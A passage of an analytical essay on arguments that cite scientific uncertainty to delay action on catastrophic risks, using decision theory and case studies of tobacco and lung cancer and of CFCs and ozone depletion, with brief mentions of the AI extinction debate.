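# Appeals to scientific uncertainty as grounds for delaying action on catastrophic risk

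## The argument from uncertainty, stated in full

An appeal to uncertainty is the argument that costly action against a risk should wait because the evidence for the risk, or the estimate of its probability, is too uncertain. Companies, governments and scientists have made this argument about cigarettes, gases that damage the ozone layer, climate change and a feared influenza epidemic in 1976. More recently, people have made it in the debate over whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. The argument deserves a hearing because money and attention that go to an imaginary danger are not available for a real one, and some of the people who asked for more evidence were right to ask. Others wanted delay for their own reasons and cited uncertainty because it was convenient.

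Written out, the argument runs:

1. Nobody has established that the harm is real, or nobody knows how probable it is.
2. Acting against it would be costly.
3. People will know more later.
4. So action should wait.

Step 4 follows only if we also assume that waiting will not do much damage, and speakers usually leave this assumption unsaid. Any one of these premises can be false even if the rest are true.

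The first fails when the evidence is better than the speaker admits. It can also be true but useless, because a standard of proof that no danger could meet can't separate real dangers from false alarms. *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, an exploratory study of environmental and technological disputes, starts from a point that scientists have understood at least since the philosopher Karl Popper: science can falsify a claim but does not prove one. Most findings are probabilistic and ambiguous, so if regulators may act only on unambiguous evidence, opponents can defeat or postpone most regulation, often for decades.

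A ban may cost a great deal and a warning label very little. Some measures also bring side benefits that offset part of their cost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reviews work by Chisholm and Clarke, who recommend "dual purpose" policies, such as steps against global climate change that also relieve local environmental problems. Where the side benefits cover the full cost, the case for acting hardly depends on whether the main danger is real.

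The third premise holds only if someone is looking for the answer and can find it before the harm occurs. If a disease takes thirty years to appear, researchers cannot study its victims until thirty years after exposure begins. Anyone who relies on this premise therefore has a reason to want evidence-seeking measures, which are cheap steps, such as monitoring or compulsory reporting, meant to find out how large the risk is. The same measure can also protect people and produce evidence. Randall, also discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the more likely a remedy is to produce new evidence, the less evidence one should demand before starting it.

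Delay can be hard to reverse, contrary to the argument's unstated assumption. Greenhouse gases emitted during a decade of waiting stay in the atmosphere for a century or more and are hard to remove. Large investments can also be hard to undo, which is why economists speak of the option value of waiting, meaning the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### Four claims that sound alike

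"The science is uncertain" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one of them may be no answer to the others.

Uncertainty can mean that the evidence for a danger falls short of proof, even when the odds are known rather well. A forecaster can give a 30% chance of a storm tomorrow without proving that one will come. Doctors routinely treat patients on the basis of probabilities like this. Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie, in *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making*, describe the "threshold approach" of Pauker and Kassirer, in which the physician uses clinical skill to assess a probability, then decides what to do by comparing it with a threshold worked out in advance.

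Uncertainty can mean that nobody can state the probability. The usual terms come from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which uses "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Knight thought the two so different that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". Fire insurers face risk, since they have statistics on many similar houses. No such record exists for a danger that has never occurred. Decision theorists add a third condition, ignorance, in which people cannot even list the possible outcomes.

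There is disagreement about how often Knight's uncertainty leaves people without a number. *Decision Theory in Medicine* recounts how theorists widened the notion of probability from the frequency of repeated events, such as rolls of dice, to a measure of confidence that a proposition is true, such as that it will rain. A person can have this second kind, called a subjective probability, about an event that has never happened. Others worry about false precision. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warns of a "tuxedo fallacy", in which people treat the world as a casino with known odds. In most cases, people seem to have a vague sense of how likely the outcomes are and could defend a range of probabilities, but not a single number within it.

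The remaining two claims are that experts disagree and that the remedy may not work. An example of Hansson's, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, has both. A lake seems to be dying for reasons that nobody fully understands. The authorities can add iron acetate to the water, which will do some harm to the land animals that drink there, or they can do nothing. Three scientific opinions are in circulation. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the outcomes are these:

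| | Iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Each expert here may be quite sure of their own opinion, and each could be sure that the lake is in trouble now. The doubt is about what happens next and whether the treatment will help. Two well-known rules for choosing without probabilities give opposite advice. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it favors doing nothing (−12 against −17). Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Adding iron acetate can fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule favors treatment. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice because treatment allows the worst possible outcome. Precaution therefore does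 not always mean intervening, and uncertainty alone is not enough to decide whether to act.

Speakers conflate the four claims partly because it is easy to move from one to another. Someone who can no longer maintain that a danger is unproven may argue instead that experts disagree, and then question the remedy. This is not necessarily dishonest, since all four doubts can be sound at once. But each calls for different evidence. Better studies of a hazard, for example, may not show whether the proposed treaty or treatment would reduce it.

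### The break-even probability

How much certainty does action need? In the simplest case there is an exact answer. Let action cost C, and let it prevent a loss of D if the danger is real. Whoever acts pays C in either case. Whoever does not act loses D with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is p × D. Acting is the cheaper course when p × D is greater than C, that is, when

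p > C / D.

The ratio C/D is the break-even probability. If C is 10 and D is 1,000, it is 1%.

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each leave work for an hour, at $10 an hour, lose $60 between them. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs the village $600. The shepherd boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his warnings might then be false.

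The rule also shows when it matters that nobody knows p. If C is still 10 and D is 1,000, and experts can say only that p is between 2% and 20%, the expected loss from inaction is between 20 and 200. Every value in that range is above 10, so action is right whether the true figure is 3% or 15%. If the whole range for p were below 1%, inaction would be right. But if the range runs from 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss is between 1 and 100, and the break-even point of 1% falls inside the range. The right choice then depends on the true value of p, and someone who says "we do not know enough" is correct.

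An evidence-seeking measure is also useful here. Suppose that p is either 0.1% or 10%, that both are equally likely, and that acting at once costs 10. A study that revealed the true figure would allow a government to pay the 10 only if p is 10% and to accept an expected loss of 1 if p is 0.1%, which averages 5.5. The study is therefore worth up to 4.5, nearly half the price of the full measure, provided that its result comes before the harm. Someone who rejects all subjective probabilities will not accept that the two values are equally likely, but it is hard to see how that person could object to finding out which is correct.

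The formula assumes that the remedy works. If action prevents the loss only with probability e, the break-even probability rises to C / (e × D). With e at 40%, the 1% above becomes 2.5%, which falls within the range from 2% to 20%, so that range no longer settles the question. The formula also leaves out the option of acting later, and it requires people to agree on a value for D, including lives and forests, in the same units as C. An enormous D also makes the threshold tiny. If D is ten million and C is 10, the threshold is one in a million, and few people would trust anybody's judgment of whether a novel danger is above or below that. Anyone who can tell a frightening enough story could then demand action. A critic who refuses to reason this way may be making a fair point about the limits of judgment, but the refusal does not show that the danger is small.

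### False alarms, missed warnings and the burden of proof

A decision under these conditions can go wrong in two ways. Acting against a danger that was not real is a false alarm, or type I error, and wastes C. Failing to act against a real danger is a missed warning, or type II error, and results in the loss D. In ordinary research, scientists guard mainly against type I errors, because a false finding, once accepted, will mislead later work, while a later study can still find a true effect that one study misses. A regulator who adopts the same priority may treat a harmful substance as safe while waiting for more evidence.

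Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* sets out the argument from inductive risk, which underlies this worry. Deciding that the evidence for a hypothesis is sufficient is partly a judgment about how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction. The most common objection is that this confuses accepting a hypothesis with acting on it, since a scientist may withhold belief while a minister acts. That seems right, but it doesn't support an appeal to uncertainty, because it means that a scientist's unwillingness to call a danger established doesn't settle whether the minister should act.

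People who fear false alarms have a valid concern that the simple formula leaves out: false alarms can make the public less likely to heed later warnings. Roulston and Smith extend their model to include this effect. In one version, where compliance rises in step with the probability threshold for warning and the cost of acting is small compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service used for its early warnings. The figure depends on some convenient assumptions about how people respond, and Roulston and Smith admit that the real relationship is poorly understood. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and it gives forecasters a legitimate reason to hold back.

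Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as overreactions and found that four were false alarms. In about a third the risk was real, in another third the science remained unsettled, and some had never led to regulation. These numbers suggest that critics claim false alarms too freely, often by treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. But the count is low in large part because a case qualified only if the government had actually regulated and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. An unsettled case therefore never counts as a false alarm, however expensive the precaution, so the four are better read as a minimum than as a measure of how often false alarms occur.

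When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and loses the argument if they don't. An appeal to uncertainty places this burden on those who warn of a risk. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference wanted to place it on those who propose a risky activity. The usual proposal is that proponents should show safety to some agreed standard, though opponents often take it as a demand for absolute proof, which nobody could meet. Where the burden falls also affects the third premise of the argument. A company that must show its product is reasonably safe has a motive to study it. If the product is presumed safe until proven otherwise, the company may prefer not to know, and the knowledge everyone is waiting for may never come.

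### The official reply, and the question it leaves

Governments gave their standard answer to the appeal to uncertainty in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states are not to cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay "cost-effective" measures against the damage. Principle 15 is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, of which philosophers have since produced many variations.

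Principle 15 is narrower than its reputation suggests. On one common reading, it bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but does not require any particular action. A government may still reject a measure because it costs too much or would not work. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein therefore call the rule trivial, arguing that no sensible person insists on complete certainty. Its defenders reply that people have repeatedly insisted on it, even when there was already some evidence of harm.

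Two words in the declaration still allow appeals to uncertainty. The first is "full". The declaration rules out only the lack of full certainty as a reason for delay, so a person can still object that the evidence is very thin. The second is "cost-effective", which the declaration does not define. If it means only the cheapest way to reach an agreed goal, nobody needs to know p. If it means that the benefits must justify the cost, somebody has to compare C with p × D, and an opponent can object that nobody can show the measure is worth its cost because nobody knows p.

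So neither the principle nor the speaker's identity is enough to separate good appeals from bad ones. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* finds resistance to precaution among vested interests that expect short-term costs and among scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept a causal link. The vested interests sometimes use manufactured doubt, which is doubt that an interested party pays for or spreads to delay action, whatever it believes. The scientists may be entirely sincere and still wait too long, while a paid skeptic can be right that p is low.

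For each historical case, then, we need to ask whether the appeal was honest caution or rationalized delay, meaning delay that people wanted for other reasons and defended by citing uncertainty. To judge this, we need to look at what people could have known about p, C and D at the time, and whether those who asked for more time did anything to find out.

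## Tobacco: the demand for proof that smoking causes cancer

The tobacco companies' refusal to admit that cigarettes cause cancer is probably the best-known appeal to uncertainty. It is also unusually easy to check, because lawsuits have since made public what the companies wrote in private. There was also a serious scientific objection to the claim that smoking causes cancer, which people tend to forget because it turned out to be wrong.

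### What researchers knew by 1954

In England and Wales, doctors attributed 612 deaths to lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Some specialists thought better diagnosis explained most of the increase. Those who thought it was real mainly suspected polluted air or tobacco. Sir Ernest Kennaway had already used statistical correlations to link cigarettes to the disease. His work had little influence, according to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British medical advice on smoking, because few people at the time accepted statistics as a valid way to explain a disease. German researchers had published comparisons of smokers and non-smokers in 1939 and 1943, but *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that English-language scientists rarely cited them until much later.

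Two large case-control studies appeared in 1950. In a study of this kind, researchers start with people who have a disease, find similar people who don't, and ask both groups about their past. The physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill worked with twenty London hospitals. For each lung cancer patient, as Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, explain, an interviewer also questioned a patient without cancer of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital. This gave 649 pairs of men and 60 pairs of women. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had published an American study a few months earlier, with 605 male cancer patients. The results for men were:

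| | Lung cancer patients | Comparison patients |
|---|---|---|
| London: non-smokers | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| London: 25 or more cigarettes a day, among smokers | 26.0% | 13.5% |
| United States: non-smokers | 1.3% | 14.6% |
| United States: more than 20 cigarettes a day | 51.2% | 19.1% |

The two teams defined a non-smoker differently, so the percentages are comparable only within each study. In London, two of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the cancer patients (an odds ratio of 14). This ratio is imprecise because it depends on only two non-smokers with cancer, but Doll and Hill calculated that chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in a million times.

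Bias, as well as chance, could have affected the result, because the interviewers nearly always knew the diagnosis and might have pressed the cancer patients harder about smoking. However, they had also questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, these people should have looked like heavy smokers too. But their habits resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer.

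Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "a factor, and an important factor" in lung cancer, although they reported three unresolved problems. Patients with lung cancer said they inhaled slightly less often than the comparison patients, while one would expect inhaling to make smoking more dangerous. *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, called this unexpected and contrasted it with Wynder and Graham's belief that inhaling was part of the explanation. Deaths had also risen much faster than tobacco consumption, and nobody knew which substance in the smoke was responsible.

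A case-control study's main weakness is its reliance on sick people's memories and a well-chosen comparison group. A cohort study avoids much of this problem by recording people's habits first and then tracking who dies. Doll and Hill followed British doctors, 40,701 of them according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, and published early results in 1954, the same year as an American cohort study by Hammond and Horn. Both studies found a much higher risk of lung cancer among smokers. Doll and Hill's 1954 paper, *The mortality of doctors in relation to their smoking habits*, also listed a dozen earlier papers, two of them their own, that agreed with one another.

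Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, argued that mathematical proof would never be possible, so action should depend on strong indications that smoking was an important cause and a very low probability that some other factor was the main one. That seems to me the right sort of answer for a scientist to give a policy maker. Korteweg thought the indications very strong, and added that each failed attempt to show that smoking was not the cause made an unknown cause less likely.

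### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's reply

The best scientific objection was that something else might cause both smoking and lung cancer. R. A. Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, suggested that some people might inherit a disposition both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers would then get more cancer even if cigarettes were harmless, and quitting would not lower their risk.

In 1950, Doll and Hill wrote that they could not imagine a common cause that would lead people first to smoke and then, 20 to 50 years later, to develop lung cancer. Their inability to imagine one was little evidence that none existed. Fisher had now proposed genes as a common cause, and the cohort studies could not rule this out. If genes led people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, following smokers and non-smokers for longer would only show the difference in their cancer rates more clearly, without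 showing what caused it.

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues published a better answer. They asked how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce the whole association. To see how the argument works, suppose that a share *s* of smokers and a smaller share *n* of non-smokers carry Fisher's gene, that carriers get lung cancer *k* times as often as other people, and that smoking itself does nothing. The risk among smokers, divided by the risk among non-smokers, is then

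R = (1 + (k − 1)s) / (1 + (k − 1)n).

R cannot be greater than k, because the top of the fraction is at most k and the bottom is at least 1. It also cannot be greater than s/n. Without the two 1s the fraction would equal s/n, and adding 1 to the top and bottom of a ratio above one brings it closer to one. So if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the gene must multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

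Even that isn't enough in practice. Suppose a gene made lung cancer 20 times as likely, and 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carried it. Finding such a gene would be extraordinary, but it would explain only a 5.6-fold risk. To explain a ninefold risk, only about 4% of non-smokers could carry it. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, describes how later statisticians sharpened Cornfield's condition by combining both requirements, and credits the 1959 paper with dealing Fisher's hypothesis "a deathblow".

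The inequality does not rule out such a gene, but after 1959 a skeptic could no longer just say that something else might be responsible. The skeptic had to accept that this other cause was extremely common among smokers, rare among everyone else and more dangerous than almost any known hereditary trait. It also had to be related to how much people smoked, since heavier smokers had more cancer. Hill made a similar point in 1965 about rival environmental causes. In a passage that *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes, he argued that a feature of life so closely linked to smoking "should be easily detectable".

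*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that the speed of the rise in lung cancer was what defeated Fisher's hypothesis in the 1950s. Lung cancer had increased enormously within a few decades, while a population's genes change far more slowly. The paper takes this as an example of how evidence that is poor by itself can be decisive in combination with other evidence. That seems right to me, although the trend was less clear-cut than the argument suggests. A determined defender could have said that the gene explained who got cancer and that car exhaust explained the rise. But this requires two unproven causes where smoking alone would suffice, and the exhaust would have to do most of its damage to people who happened to smoke.

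A direct test would have been to assign young people at random to smoke or not and follow them into old age. The next best test is to compare identical twins of whom only one smokes. Researchers eventually did this and found more lung cancer in the twins who smoked, but they did not publish the results until 1996. Anyone who had insisted on that evidence would have waited nearly forty years after Cornfield's paper.

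Fisher's critics have also pointed to his work as a consultant to the tobacco industry. This work matters for anything we would have to take on trust, such as Fisher's choice of which findings to stress or his judgment of how plausible the gene was. Readers who could not follow the statistics had to rely on that judgment, and they had a right to know that the industry paid him. The payments have no bearing on whether a common cause was possible or whether Cornfield's algebra is correct.

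### The industry's campaign

The public learned of the danger mainly through magazines. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton". In a study the following year, doctors painted mice with cigarette tar and the mice developed cancers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), relying on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, recounts that the heads of six American tobacco companies then hired Hill and Knowlton, a New York public relations firm. At a meeting in December 1953 they decided to use science of their own to counter the research.

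In 1954 tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under C. C. Little, a prominent geneticist. Its official purpose was to support research on smoking and health. The same year the committee published a pamphlet, "A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy", and sent it to almost 200,000 people in medicine, the press and government. The pamphlet stressed studies favorable to tobacco and questioned the others.

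The companies said that more research was necessary and paid for some, as an honest doubter should, but the committee looked mainly for research that would weaken the case against cigarettes. Sound research could serve this purpose. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His findings helped the companies by drawing attention to a cause of lung cancer other than cigarettes.

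An effort to gather evidence should be able to produce an answer its sponsor dislikes, and the tobacco industry's own research gives little reassurance that it could. The U.S. Surgeon General's 1964 report considered two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* explains that the studies compared tobacco workers, many of whom smoked heavily, with the general population, and did not record which workers smoked. People with jobs are healthier on average than the general population, which includes people too ill to work, so the comparison could easily hide a real effect of smoking. The Surgeon General's committee dismissed both studies.

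The fullest account of what the companies believed comes from a civil racketeering case that the U.S. Department of Justice brought against them. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that they had conspired to deceive the public, and according to CNN Money (2006) she dated the conspiracy to the 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006) accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, though the evidence was growing. But she also found that the companies recognized this evidence internally before 1964, and that in the 1950s they began a joint campaign to "falsely deny and distort" the link between smoking and disease.

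In 1955 a person could honestly have said that some scientists were still unconvinced that smoking causes cancer. The companies were wrong to tell the public that the evidence was weak while taking it seriously in their own documents. Kessler treats the Surgeon General's 1964 report as the point at which scientists agreed, so after that the companies could no longer honestly cite scientific disagreement. They continued their denials, and she found that as late as 2005 they still did not admit in public what they had recognized in private decades earlier.

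The judge's findings on motive closely fit the definition of rationalized delay. Tompkins County's *US Cigarette Companies Liable for Violating Federal Anti-Racketeering Statute*, a summary favorable to the ruling, lists what the companies feared an admission would bring, including government regulation, lawsuits by sick smokers, and loss of social acceptance and profit. It also describes the court's rejection of a contradictory defense. The companies claimed both that everybody knew cigarettes were dangerous, which would make any illness the smoker's own fault, and that nobody knew what caused lung cancer. Making both claims suggests that the companies were not really unsure.

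Philip Morris and its parent Altria called the verdict "not supported by the law or the evidence" and announced an appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court affirmed the decision in part and vacated it in part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2010, according to an appendix to a later report by the U.S. Surgeon General. Kessler had also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. These ran in 2017 and 2018, more than a decade after the order, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

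### How true studies can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to find out how the 1954 pamphlet could deceive careful readers even if every study in it was genuine.

In the model, a group of scientists must choose between two actions. Action A is known to succeed half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but as far as the scientists can tell, it might equally be slightly worse, at 45%. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In each round, those who favor B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with their neighbors in the network. Everyone who receives the results updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The scientists usually end up nearly certain that B is better.

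There are also policy makers, who do no research, listen to some of the scientists and start out skeptical. A propagandist sees every result but forwards to the policy makers only those that favor A. The propagandist does not fabricate results or influence the scientists. Under many settings, the scientists still become nearly certain that B is better, while the policy makers become nearly certain that it is worse.

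If B succeeds 55% of the time and each study consists of ten trials, about 26% of studies, or roughly five in twenty, will have fewer than five successes and so make B look worse than A. A policy maker who starts with a 25% belief in B and sees all twenty studies, with the average result of 110 successes in 200 trials, will raise that belief to about 95%. If the policy maker sees only five studies with four successes each, the belief will fall to about 4%. The calculation is correct in both cases, but in the second the policy maker mistakes a selection of studies for a fair sample.

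In the full model the policy makers also hear from some scientists directly, so the outcome depends on the relative influence of the scientists and the propagandist. The policy makers do better when they listen to more scientists, when the difference between A and B is large, and when the studies are large. With 1,000 trials per study, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to forward. A bigger scientific community does not necessarily help, because if each policy maker can follow only a few scientists, more research may just give the propagandist more misleading results to collect.

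Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a propagandist who runs experiments and publishes only the convenient results. This works best with many tiny studies, but it costs more than forwarding other people's work and is easier to detect. In another version, a journalist replaces the propagandist and, to be fair, reports one result from each side in every round. The policy makers still approach the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything. From 1949 to 1987 American broadcasters had to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to get its science on the air.

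The model explains the general danger, but I think it fits tobacco less well than it first appears to. Selective sharing works best when effects are small and studies often contradict each other, whereas the effect of smoking on lung cancer was large. Of the 25 case-control studies behind the 1964 report, 23 found a statistically significant link, and in the seven cohort studies combined, smokers died of lung cancer at about eleven times the rate of non-smokers. The industry had few genuine negative results to forward, which may be why true findings about other causes of cancer, like Hueper's on asbestos, were so valuable to it.

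Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't prove what caused the delay over tobacco. Governments might have moved slowly even if the industry had kept quiet, because smoking was an ingrained habit, including among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave money to politicians. Kinlen (2005) recalls in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* that about 80% of men in Britain smoked in 1950.

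The policy makers in the model also never ask how the evidence reached them, though real ones can. A reader who knows that a pamphlet comes from the tobacco industry can discount it or ask to see the studies it leaves out. This doesn't work when the reader doesn't know who chose the evidence, and the industry helped to obscure this by putting a respected geneticist at the head of its committee.

### Acting before the proof is complete

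In a 1965 lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine, Hill argued that all scientific work is incomplete and open to revision, but that this does not entitle anyone to disregard the knowledge they already have or to put off the action it seems to call for. The lecture is famous for its nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal, which students often learn as a checklist, although Hill did not intend one. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* argues that this focus on the considerations has led people to ignore what he said about policy.

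This is an effective reply to the companies, because they were asking for a completeness that no science has, but it leaves open how much knowledge each action requires. The break-even probability from the previous section helps here. Imagine a British official in the early 1950s who thought Fisher as likely to be right as wrong, and who assumed that smoking, if it was harmful at all, caused half of the recorded lung cancer deaths. At the 1947 level, the expected toll was over 2,300 deaths a year in England and Wales. A public warning would have been a very small burden by comparison. A ban would have been a much greater one in a country where most men smoked, and an official could reasonably have wanted better evidence before proposing it.

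In the 1950s, a person could think the science was unfinished, oppose a ban on smoking, and still favor telling people plainly about the risk. The tobacco companies opposed even telling people, and it is hard to justify that by the cost to anyone but the companies.

### Where tobacco is a poor model

People often compare oil companies, and more recently AI companies, with the tobacco firms of the 1950s. The comparison may be fair about motives or methods, but it can mislead about the evidence. Lung cancer was already killing thousands of people a year when Doll and Hill began their interviews, so researchers could count the deaths and compare smokers with non-smokers living in the same cities at the same time. In about fifteen years they turned an uncertainty, in Knight's terms, into a risk.

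Researchers studying a catastrophe that has never happened have no patients to interview and no comparison group. They also can't use Cornfield's inequality, which requires a measured risk ratio. Someone who says that the probability of such an event is unknown may therefore be right, whereas a cigarette company that said the same about smoking and cancer in 1970 was not. The tobacco companies also had evidence in their files that contradicted their advertising. A firm that creates an unprecedented danger may have documents that record a great deal of worry and still know little more about the odds than its critics do.

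However, the lack of victims does not make waiting safer. Smoking killed people gradually, and each year of public disbelief led to more deaths, but changing course in 1964 could still save many of those who were alive. If a harm arrives all at once and cannot be undone, the first countable deaths may come too late to be useful as evidence.

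## Ozone: a treaty signed before the cause was settled

Ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, is scarce even in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Even so, it absorbs almost all of the sun's ultraviolet light in the range that damages living things. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that a family of useful industrial gases would destroy some of this ozone. Unlike Doll and Hill, they had no patients to count, and they had no measured loss of ozone. The United States banned most uses of the gases in spray cans in 1978. In September 1987 governments signed a treaty to halve production of the gases, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole in the ozone over Antarctica.

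### How a spray can could damage the stratosphere

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam because they are nontoxic and hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last. Rain does not wash them out, the oceans take up little, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere passes through them without breaking them. Molina and Rowland calculated that a CFC molecule would survive for 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up to a height of 20 to 40 kilometers. The ultraviolet light there has shorter wavelengths and enough energy to knock off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone in two steps:

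Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the ClO loses that atom to a free oxygen atom, and the chlorine can start again. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, driving the reaction without being used up. According to Cicerone's *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, if a cycle like this runs 10,000 times before something interrupts it, a gas present at parts per billion can control another present at ten parts per million.

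Chlorine stops destroying ozone when it reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, but a hydroxyl radical (OH, a very reactive fragment of a water molecule) can later release the chlorine. Ozone loss therefore depends on the amount of hydroxyl, which chemists in 1974 knew only roughly. Molina and Rowland also had to guess how quickly air mixes upward, and their figure for ultraviolet light at 30 kilometers could have been wrong by a factor of two or three. They left out reactions on the surface of airborne particles because chemists knew almost nothing about them. Such reactions on polar cloud particles later turned out to be central to the Antarctic ozone hole.

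Because the process was slow, a government that waited to measure ozone loss before acting was accepting a larger loss later. In 1974 the air held only about five years' worth of CFC production. If factories had kept emitting at the same rate, the concentration would have risen for decades and leveled off at 10 to 30 times its 1974 level. Even if governments cut emissions as soon as they measured a loss, it would get worse for some time because gas already released would still be rising toward the ozone layer.

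### The estimates go up and come down again

The US National Academy of Sciences assessed the danger four times in eight years:

| Year of assessment | Eventual loss of ozone from continued CFC release |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 2–20%, best estimate about 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

On 13 September 1976, the Academy released the first estimate in a pair of reports, according to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977). The Academy expected the loss to be slow, at about 0.1% a year at first and 3.5% after fifty years, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*. The second estimate was more alarming, with half of the 16.5% due within thirty years. But Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, also described a British government report which held that scientists understood too little for such numbers to mean much.

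The estimates of ozone loss rose and fell because chemists revised their models, not because of observations of the ozone layer. Cicerone, whose paper is an appendix to the Academy's 1982 report, traces the changes to new laboratory measurements of reaction rates and to molecules that earlier models had left out. After 1979, for example, chemists found that several reactions that use up hydroxyl go faster than they had thought. With less hydroxyl in the models, less chlorine escaped from hydrogen chloride, and the calculated ozone loss dropped to perhaps 6%. Cicerone expected the estimates to keep oscillating and warned that they could be too high or too low.

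So people who said in 1980 that nobody could give a reliable figure were right, and some experts had underestimated the uncertainty. NASA's estimate at the end of the 1970s was 15 to 18%, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 7.5% and 29.8%. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980), a European Commission text, explains that this range allowed for uncertainty about the chemistry. By 1984 the Academy's estimate was far below 7.5%. The NASA researchers had presumably allowed for errors in the reactions they knew about, but not enough for the reactions they had missed. The Academy's vague range from 1976, however, contains every estimate it published later.

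By 1982, Cicerone wrote, field measurements had supported every element of Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, and there was no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly attack ozone at a height of about 40 kilometers. Scientists still didn't know how much extra ozone would form lower down. It might nearly make up for the loss, but ozone would then have shifted to different heights and latitudes, which could affect the climate. In 1985, when the Academy's estimate was at its lowest, an international assessment still ranked the two main CFCs among the principal threats to the ozone layer, according to NOAA's *Model Predictions*.

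The failure to detect a decline in total ozone also meant little. At 0.1% a year, a decade of losses would come to 1%. Cicerone cites a calculation that exhaust from ordinary airliners could have added about 1.5% to total ozone over the Northern Hemisphere during the 1970s, enough to hide that loss.

### DuPont's promise

DuPont made more than half of the CFCs in the United States and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *Du Pont*, a case study hostile to the company, DuPont promised in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975 to stop making CFCs "should reputable evidence show" that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Smith (1998) records a similar promise to Congress that used the phrase "credible scientific data". According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont also asked the government to wait two or three years while researchers resolved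 the uncertainties. DuPont and other manufacturers put $3–5 million into academic research.

DuPont's appeal to uncertainty was much better than any the tobacco companies made. It had a time limit, a condition for stopping production and money for research. A three-year delay would also have done fairly little damage, roughly 0.3% of the ozone layer at the Academy's rate of 0.1% a year. The condition was the weak point, because DuPont did not say what would count as reputable evidence and would itself judge whether that evidence had arrived. If the company meant a measured loss of ozone, then because of the lag, it was promising to stop only when it was too late to prevent further damage.

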